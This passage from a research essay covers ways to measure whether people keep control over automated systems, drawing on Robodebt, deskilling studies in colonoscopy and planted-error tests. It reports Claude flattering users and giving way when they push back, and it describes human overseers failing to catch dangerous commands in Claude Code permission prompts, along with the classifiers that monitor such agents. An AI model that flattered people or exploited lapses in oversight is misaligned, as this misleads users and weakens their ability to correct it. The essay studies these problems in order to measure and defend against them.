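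Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat from AI persuasion, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through a political argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that, across 18,978 conversations, their AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, largely because they could produce more information more quickly. But the participants had signed up for those conversations, so these results may overstate the threat in the same way. In the forum post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues more broadly that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, even though every political campaign now has access to the technology. That argument depends on people's ability to spot covert campaigns, but the field experiment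 does not.

The experiment is good evidence that a couple of months with a chatbot doesn't make people easy to steer. If participants had come to defer to the chatbot in general, its arguments should have become more and more persuasive, and the total effect should have been larger than one point. The small effect is also evidence against the faster rates of growth in reliance that Oberman's model allows, at least on politics.

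It is less informative about the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Users in those conversations raised the subject themselves, asked for a verdict, and often discussed it at length, so it got far more attention than a policy that comes up in passing. The decisions were also personal, and someone might ignore what an assistant tells her about taxation but still let it write every message to her husband. An adviser that mostly agrees with people, as Claude did in many of these conversations, could also become influential without changing their opinions.

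### Measuring the assistant's behaviour

Developers can also measure how the assistant behaves, without relying on users to notice a problem. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude flattered the user in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

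Flattery was twice as common in conversations where the user pushed back (18%) as in those where the user did not (9%). This makes it harder to treat pushback as a sign of independence. A woman who objects to Claude's assessment of her marriage, and then sees Claude adopt her view, may feel in charge of the conversation even though she has lost the benefit of an independent opinion.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. It tested them by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered people. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not establish how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because the models also differed in other ways. Still, flattery can evidently be reduced, so the rates from December 2025 may not apply to later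 models.

Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench*, for comparing assistants from different companies. It tests six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. They found low to moderate support for human agency overall, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, which is a good reason to report the six scores separately. A benchmark like this is easy to repeat for every new model. But it measures only the assistant's behaviour, so a model could do well on all six tests while its users became unable to manage without it.

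Outside researchers have also begun to get some access to conversation records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions. Anthropic ran the analysis on about 250,000 conversations per group and gave them counts and summaries. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, prevent misuse, keep company information confidential or correct errors, but the groups were free to publish unflattering findings.

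In its appendix to that publication, Anthropic warns the three groups that its analysis tool sometimes "assume[s] the worst", partly because the tool's instructions slightly favour summaries that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues used the same tool, so their more alarming summaries may exaggerate what happened. The warning applies less to their rates, which came from separate classifiers that could return "none".

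The pilot let outsiders ask questions but not follow anyone over time. Every study draws a new random sample, which helps protect users' privacy, and the researchers never see individual conversations. They can count how many people ask Claude to make a decision for them in a given month, but they cannot tell whether those people made such decisions themselves a year earlier. To find out, researchers would need volunteers who agreed to have their conversations linked over many months and who would sometimes try to manage without the assistant.

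## Testing whether decisions can be reversed and systems left

Conversation records show what people ask a system to do, but rarely whether they could undo the result or manage without the system. The surest way to find out is to have someone try. In a reversal test, someone tries to undo a real or staged decision, and investigators record whether it worked, how long it took and what it cost. Investigators can also test exit by having people stop using a system and recording what happens.

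### What to record when people challenge a decision

A useful record of appeals includes the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change, the time this takes, the cost to the person who complained, and how much of the harm the organisation repairs afterwards.

In Australia, people who disagree with a decision about their benefits can ask the agency for an internal review and then take the case to an independent tribunal. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* reports that the tribunal changed 26% of the decisions that reached it in 2022–23 and 49% in 2023–24. The median case took 11 weeks in the first year and 15 in the second.

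The jump to 49% may reflect an old fault rather than a sudden fall in the quality of the agency's decisions. According to a note to the figures, the tribunal ruled that year on a number of cases involving a way of apportioning income that turned out to be unlawful, and that the agency had stopped using in December 2020. If those cases explain the jump, the figure moved about three years after the fault ended.

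The share of successful appeals also depends on who appeals. Suppose a system makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year. If 1,000 people appeal and 400 win, the 40% success rate sounds healthy, but 92% of the errors still stand. To estimate the share of errors left uncorrected, an independent reviewer would have to redo a random sample of all decisions, including ones that nobody challenged.

The burden of an appeal includes the hours people spend looking for old payslips, any fees, and what happens to them while they wait. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while somebody is disputing it. Without such a rule, a poor household may run out of money before its appeal is decided. Investigators should also count the people who start an appeal and give up, because averages for completed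 cases leave them out.

Repair needs its own entry because reversing a decision may come too late to help. If the council in the automated town restored a bus route after two years, a resident who had lost her job because she couldn't get to work would not get it back.

### Why few people may appeal

A low appeal rate may mean that people are satisfied, that they don't know they can appeal, or that they think appealing would be pointless. The Administrative Review Council summarises evidence given to the royal commission and to parliamentary inquiries about what happened to Australian benefit claimants. Some reportedly weren't given adequate reasons for decisions, or were given conflicting information about their rights. Others reportedly asked for a formal internal review and were refused, or were given a less formal reassessment instead. The benefits agency publishes no figures on how many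 people request internal reviews, how long the reviews take or how they end, so outsiders can't tell at what stage most people give up.

An experiment could separate the explanations. The town's council could randomly assign residents who had received an unfavourable decision to four groups. The first would get the usual letter, the second clear instructions on how to appeal, the third those instructions and the success rate of past appeals, and the fourth the instructions and an adviser who offered to file the appeal. Trained testers would also appeal against staged decisions that contained an obvious error.

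| Result | Likely reason for the low appeal rate |
|---|---|
| A clear explanation leads to more appeals | People did not know they could appeal |
| Adding the success rate leads to more still | People thought their chances were worse than they are |
| Adding an adviser leads to more still | Appealing takes too much time or effort |
| Staged appeals against obvious errors fail | Appealing really is hopeless |
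| No group appeals more, and staged appeals succeed | Most people are satisfied |

Several of these could be true at once. Even the last result would not prove that the decisions were right, because residents may accept a wrong decision they cannot recognise as wrong. The council would still need the independent check on unchallenged decisions.

The test needs fairly few staged appeals. If 45 out of 50 succeed, the true success rate is probably between about 79% and 96%, which is enough to rule out a system that corrects only half of its obvious errors. Reviewers should not know which cases are staged. Testers are likely to be more persistent and better with forms than the average claimant, so the council should recruit some testers who normally use the service.

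### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. Justice Kyrou (2024) describes the scheme in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The government piloted it in 2015, launched its online platform in September 2016 and ended it in June 2020. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

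This gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her earnings over the whole year at $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated the most suspicious mismatches by hand, often contacting the employer. Under the scheme, the student had to disprove the figure herself. If she didn't reply, or the department rejected her explanation, it assumed she owed the money, and it could add a 10% fee. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750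 million from 381,000 people, several of whom took their own lives while the government was pursuing them.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but it is still a good test of reversal indicators because a machine made the decisions, few officials were involved, and the eventual verdict on the scheme is clear.

The share of debts that the department cancelled or reduced once the person got in touch would have been the first indicator to change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, this share averaged about 16% before April 2017, roughly double the rate for the department's other debt programmes. Between July 2016 and March 2017, the department reduced 7,456 debts to zero and lowered another 12,524, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. An official who compared the programmes every month could probably have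 noticed the difference within a few months of the launch.

Tribunal appeals were a much slower signal. By 28 February 2017, only 106 people had applied to the tribunal about the scheme that financial year, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). The department had raised more than 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016 alone, as SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reported, so there was about one application for every 1,250 debts. The Ombudsman told the Parliament of Australia that it had received only 331 complaints in five months. A tribunal source told The Guardian that such debts needed at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal, so the small number of early appeals was not evidence that people accepted the scheme.

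According to the same report, the tribunal set aside or varied about 40% of the debt decisions appealed to it in the year to March 2017, but most of these debts probably predated Robodebt. The figure for all benefit decisions in 2015–16, 22%, is an imprecise comparison because it includes decisions that had nothing to do with debt.

The early indicator then falsely suggested that the problem had been fixed. After April 2017, the share of debts cancelled or reduced fell to about 8%, in line with other programmes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman credited the department's efforts to avoid overcharging people. But averaging was still unlawful. The share measured how often people persuaded the department to cancel or reduce a debt under its own rules, so it could return to normal even though a central rule was wrong.

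Anyone who had tallied the tribunal's reasons would have seen the problem. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that he reached the same conclusion four more times that year, and that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in the 114 decisions that accepted averaging.

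Almost nobody heard about these rulings because the tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the results. A further appeal by the department would have made the issue public, but the department accepted each defeat and kept using the method. In May 2018 one internal recommendation opposed an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The manager of the department's appeals branch later told the royal commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily reported. Even if that is true, tallying the grounds on which the department kept losing would have required far less reading.

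Outside scrutiny also failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its investigation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

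An individual could therefore get a debt cancelled within months, while the rule that produced it stayed in use for 32 months after Carney's first ruling. A reversal test should measure how long it takes to reverse a decision and how long it takes to change the rule behind it. After a tester wins a staged appeal, a second tester can submit an identical case to see whether the system repeats the mistake, as Robodebt would have done for years.

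The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. People got their money back, but nothing could repair the worst of the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment, which concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

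Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish rulings that involve significant points of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou believes a tribunal with these duties would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. This is plausible for a fault as plain as averaging, but such a tribunal still depends on people appealing. The old tribunal made only one critical ruling for roughly every 880 people the scheme wrongly charged.

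Robodebt made people miserable, and by the end of 2016 newspapers were full of their stories. This public anger appeared about as early as the best reversal indicators. The automated town would lack that warning, because a system that takes decisions out of people's hands while treating them pleasantly would produce no such stories. Somebody would already have to be watching the indicators to notice the loss of control.

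### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Appeals, complaints and voting a government out are all forms of voice. A credible threat to leave can make voice more effective, because managers who fear losing customers have a reason to listen.

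Letting people leave a system can also weaken the pressure to improve it. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways remained poor even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways could afford to lose these customers because public money covered the shortfall. A town that let dissatisfied residents opt out of its automated system might similarly lose the system's best critics.

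To be able to leave a system in practice, a resident needs a legal right to leave, a real alternative, and a way to switch without spending too much time or money. If the alternative is doing the work herself, she also needs enough skill to do it. She may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, her contract may let her cancel at any time, but every other provider may use the same software. Or she may have a good alternative but need 30 hours to move her records to it.

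| Requirement | How to test it | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to leave | Volunteers ask to opt out | Penalties that come later |
| Real alternative | Volunteers switch; investigators check what still works during an outage | Whether the alternative could serve everyone |
| Bearable cost | Volunteers record their time, money and lost data | Higher costs for people who would not volunteer |
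| Skill to manage alone | Staff work without the system in a drill | Skills that fade after the drill |

A switching trial would randomly assign some willing users to leave a system for a few months, then compare them with users who stayed. The two-week break from ChatGPT described earlier shows that such a trial is feasible, although it measured loneliness and time spent with other people, not how well participants did their usual tasks without AI. A switching trial should also record how many people tried to leave and failed.

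Switching costs can be expressed as the amount by which a provider could worsen its service without losing customers. If leaving costs $600 and a customer expects to stay for two years, she has no financial reason to leave until the service becomes more than $25 a month worse than the alternative. Her option to leave guarantees her a minimum value, and a higher switching cost lowers that minimum even if the service is currently excellent.

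Unplanned outages test whether people can work without a system. Investigators can record how much of the normal work people completed, how they did it and how many errors they made. Outages can also reveal shared dependencies. If two supposedly independent permit systems fail in the same minute, they probably share a supplier, and neither is a real alternative to the other. The main weakness of this test is that most outages are short. An office that sends everyone home for the afternoon and catches up the next day has not shown that it could manage for a month without the system.

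In a drill, the organisation deliberately switches the system off for a period it chooses. Surprise drills are more informative than announced ones, because staff who know the date can study the old procedures beforehand. The organisation also needs a record of how well people did the work before automation, or it will have nothing to compare the results with.

Longer interruptions can expose gaps in skill that nobody noticed in daily work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

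### Evidence that skills fade

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres after they introduced such a tool in some examinations but not others. Their 2025 study covered 19 doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

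The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648) in colonoscopies they performed *without* the tool, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions differences between the patients, seasonal variation and longer trends. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or just paid less attention. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Lost attention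 might return faster than lost skill, but either loss would be just as bad for a patient examined on a day when the tool was unavailable.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

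| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The two studies may both be right, because they tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the tool has gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.)

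Other explanations are less comforting. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The margin of error for this group also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months between the first and third phases, but the trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI held them back. Like the Polish study, the trial was not randomised, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

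A randomised trial by Anthropic, described by Lenharo, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In the trial, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The trial covered only one task and tested new knowledge rather than the loss of an old skill. But an organisation that wants to be able to leave a system needs new staff to learn the work as well as existing staff to remember it.

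The difference between the Polish and Norwegian designs is useful for drills. Testing people on a day without the tool, during a period when they normally use it, shows how they would cope with an outage. Testing them again after several weeks without it better indicates how they would cope if they stopped using it for good.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People often lose skills without becoming less free. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, as Lenharo notes, but most drivers have lost very little control. They still choose the destination and can see when they have arrived at the wrong place. If the signal fails, they can follow road signs or ask for directions, and will probably lose half an hour at most.

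In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons no longer need to open it for many of these complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it is a fair reason not to treat every lost skill as a warning.

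Both examples depend on conditions that do not always hold. Drivers notice when navigation fails, and surgeons acquired another way to deal with complications. Until then, a patient with a serious complication needed someone who could open the abdomen. Colonoscopy differs from driving because a missed adenoma may cause no symptoms for years. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas unaided is also less able to tell when the tool has missed one. Whether human reviewers catch such errors needs a separate test.

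People planning a drill would therefore sensibly start with the outcome that users want to keep under their control, then identify the skills those users would need if the system failed or began to serve them badly. A driver probably wouldn't need to know how to read a map. The town would need people who could write a bus timetable, though most residents wouldn't need to know how as long as enough others did.

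### When anyone can leave but everyone cannot

Exit tests usually follow individuals, so they can overstate a town's freedom to leave a system when only a few residents could leave at once. Suppose the automated system handles 1,000 permit applications a week, and the council has two clerks who can together process 40 a week by hand. A trial with 20 volunteers would find that everyone who opted out got a permit promptly. But if 10% of applicants opted out, the clerks would receive 100 applications a week, and their backlog would grow by 60 every week.

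The same can happen with skills. A firm that wants to stop using the system can hire one of the few planners who still know the permit rules, but the whole town would need ten and only two are left. Firms and residents stopped paying for planners when the system became cheaper, young people stopped training for a job with few openings, and most of the existing planners retired. No single firm or resident caused the shortage.

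A group may also be able to leave a system that its members cannot leave individually. A resident may have no right to opt out of the automated timetable, but the council could cancel the contract and run the buses itself. Investigators should therefore test individual and collective exit separately.

To test whether the whole town could leave the system, the council could move a growing share of the work off it, say 2% in the first month, then 5%, then 20%, and record when delays or errors became unacceptable. It could stop the test at that point, without shutting down the whole service. It should also compare how long the town would need to rebuild its own capacity with how long it could wait. If the contract lets the council leave with 90 days' notice but training a planner takes three years, the town could not use that right for most of those three years.

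## Testing whether human overseers still catch errors

Reversal and exit tests both start with somebody who objects to a decision or wants to leave a system. Many wrong decisions go unchallenged because the people they harm can't recognise the mistake. Organisations that automate their work therefore often keep human reviewers to stop bad decisions before they take effect. The reviewers' oversight capacity is their ability to notice a bad decision and get it stopped or changed. This capacity can fall a long way even while the reviewers keep their jobs and their formal power to reject decisions.

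### From an error to its correction

Imagine that the automated town's council hires a reviewer to check permit decisions before the system sends them out. To stop a wrongful refusal, she has to receive the case, have enough time and information to judge it, notice that it is wrong, and be willing to object. Her objection then has to change the decision. The council can measure each step:

| Step | What to measure |
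|---|---|
| The case reaches her | Share of a random sample of decisions that a person saw before they took effect |
| She has time and information | Minutes available per case, compared with the minutes a careful check takes; share of files that contain the necessary facts |
| She notices the error | Share of known errors, slipped into her normal work, that she identifies |
| She is willing to object | Of the errors she says in confidence that she noticed, the share she formally rejected |
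| Her objection takes effect | Share of objections that change the decision in time, and how long each takes |

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time once the earlier steps have worked, the reviewer stops 59% of errors (0.9⁵). The other 41% get through, even though a manager checking any one step would probably be satisfied with it. Perfecting a single step raises the total only to 66%. A very weak step matters more, because a reviewer who notices 20% of errors can stop at most 20%, however well the other steps work.

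This multiplication can give the wrong result if the council measures each step on different cases. Complicated applications take longer to check and their errors are harder to spot, so the two steps tend to fail on the same applications. It is safer to send one set of test errors through the whole process and count how many the council corrects.

A second reviewer would help a great deal if she missed different errors from the first. If each independently let through 41% of errors, together they would let through only 17%. But they would probably work from the same file, to the same deadline and for the same manager, so they would tend to miss the same errors.

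### Why override rates mislead

The figure that an organisation is most likely to have already is the override rate, which is the share of the system's decisions that reviewers reject or change. A low rate is what an excellent system would produce, but an inattentive reviewer would produce it too:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Wrong decisions | Share caught | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
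| Excellent system, attentive reviewer | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Trends are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% over two years, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A minimum rate would not help, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good decisions at random.

The override rate depends on three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they reject by mistake. Then

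override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The council can estimate *h* by giving reviewers cases known to be wrong, and *f* by giving them cases known to be right. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of the wrong cases and 1% of the right ones, and their ordinary override rate is 3%. Then *e*, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, is about 5%. Reviewers miss 60% of those, so about three in 100 decisions are still wrong after review. This calculation assumes that the test errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

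Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked by default for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. This figure doesn't show how many errors they catch, because most of the commands are probably safe and careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code also asks users to approve plans for a piece of work, and they reject 39% of those, so they are evidently willing to object. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, so this figure doesn't show how many errors they catch either.

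### Planted errors at airport checkpoints

In a planted-error test, an organisation slips known errors into a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed the idea in 1964 for people who monitored radar screens or inspected industrial products. Airport security has used the method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator bringing it to airport checkpoints.

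Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, so the test does not let an unchecked bag through. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set level must have more training.

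Airports need the test because real bombs and guns are so rare that a record of real catches is little evidence of a screener's skill. People are also less likely to spot a target they seldom see. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so its reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Planted errors counteract this by giving reviewers something to find. A council that tested its reviewers for only one month a year might therefore measure them at their most alert, so it would do better to plant errors all year.

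Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether scores on planted images reflect the ability to find real objects. They used four years of data from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation above average corresponded to finding about 85%. Earlier evidence was less clear. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another.

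Scores on planted images rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. At another airport, screeners judged about a third of the planted images to look unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through. An organisation can keep its test useful by removing the planted errors that nearly everyone catches.

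Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted images it takes to score one screener. About 100 were enough for a rough ranking, as long as the images were not too easy. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, it took between 159 and 324 to meet the usual standard of reliability, depending on the period. Airport screeners see an average of 345 planted images in six months, but most reviewers handle far fewer cases. Someone who checks 20 permits a week, 3% of them planted, would need more than three years to see 100 planted permits. An office with ten such reviewers would reach 100 in about four months. If they caught 80 of the 100, the office's true detection rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the office, but it doesn't identify which reviewers are responsible.

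Councils can also use planted errors to detect when reviewers start to tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. Their detection rate first dropped by 2%, then fell faster as the shift went on. Councils should therefore record how long each reviewer had been working, and how many cases were waiting, when each planted error appeared.

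### How well people supervise AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite one's own knowledge or evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Correct suggestions presumably helped them, so lost judgement doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, even the experts accepted many wrong suggestions that they would have been expected to catch.

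Anthropic's test of people supervising Claude Code had a worse result. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's engineers call this kind of decline approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

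Working developers may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and each saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

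The automated check, called auto mode, uses a separate AI classifier to block risky actions. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Humans stopped six that it allowed, so requiring both would have raised the total to 89.6%. On this evidence, removing the prompts barely reduces users' safety. But it changes what they need to oversee, because they now depend on a classifier that few of them could evaluate. Someone also has to test the classifier with planted errors, as the safety company Apollo Research did by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes in response, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

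Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense only if people pay much more attention when the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test. A company that relies on such reviews should test them by planting errors.

Feedback may be one reason airport screeners do so much better than the testers. Screeners learn within seconds whether a suspicion was right, and their job is to look for threats. Someone approving commands usually has another task in mind and may never learn that a command did damage. The experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier fit this explanation, since people discounted a consistently wrong AI only if someone had told them the correct answers.

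### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

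As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from checking every step to watching for trouble, though approvals alone would suggest that people were giving up control. Watching for trouble could stop more dangerous actions than checking every step. A user who approves every action sees each dangerous command in time to block it, but if she notices only 14% of them, she stops 14%. If another user lets the agent run, looks at the relevant part of the work 40% of the time, spots the problem in 60% of those cases, and steps in early enough in 80% of those, she stops 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 19%, of the dangerous actions, with far fewer approvals.

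Her advantage depends on having time to step in. If the agent is deleting files that have no backup, she may be early enough only 20% of the time, and would then stop about 5% of errors. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so there should usually be time to repair a mistake. But Anthropic used Claude to make this estimate, and Claude could not see everything that happened afterwards. She must also be able to tell what the agent is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening in frontier models.

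Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight too. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, their interruptions correct Claude or supply missing context in roughly 3% of turns. The Decoder was less impressed by the increase than Anthropic, observing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

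Part of the increase may be automatic, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected and may have supervised the agent differently from the beginning. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As with override rates, the drop could mean that Claude needed less correction or that staff were watching less closely.

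Researchers could settle the matter with a planted-error test: give new and experienced users the same staged mistakes, let each group supervise in its usual way, and count how many mistakes each group stops before any lasting damage. This would be more useful than continuing to count approvals, especially since Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. Approvals will now fall sharply whether or not users have become less attentive.

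Averages over all tasks can also hide lower human involvement in complex work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of the actions on the most complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An organisation should therefore report oversight separately for its most consequential work, where a single missed error may matter more than hundreds of small ones.

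### Errors nobody thought to plant

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends planting errors to find out whether people are "rubber-stamping" an AI's decisions. A commenter on the post objects that such tests concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to stage. They also miss institutional reasons for not acting, such as fear of legal liability or a slow response to a correctly identified problem.

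Both parts of the objection are right. A permit office that plants wrong addresses and missing signatures will learn only how well its reviewers catch those errors. If the system has begun to refuse permits to one neighbourhood for no good reason, each refusal may look normal by itself, and a reviewer with a perfect score on the planted errors could approve all of them. Robodebt illustrates the part about institutions. A test of whether people could spot the error would have given a reassuring result, since the department's own lawyers had spotted it, but the department kept averaging incomes for years afterwards.

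The council already needs experts to check a random sample of decisions independently, to estimate how many errors go uncorrected. If the experts don't see what the system or the reviewer decided, this check can also reveal kinds of mistake that nobody had imagined, which the council can then add to the planted errors. The council should also look for patterns across many decisions, by comparing refusals between neighbourhoods or from month to month. People outside the team that built the system should choose the planted errors, because its builders are likely to think of failures they have already guarded against.

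To test willingness and effect, the council has to keep following a planted error after the reviewer notices it. It could invent an applicant, have the system wrongly refuse the permit, and check whether the applicant eventually gets it. Because the applicant isn't real, the test can run to the end without harming anyone. The tests at most airports and in Anthropic's experiment end when the person presses a button, so they don't show what the organisation would do next.

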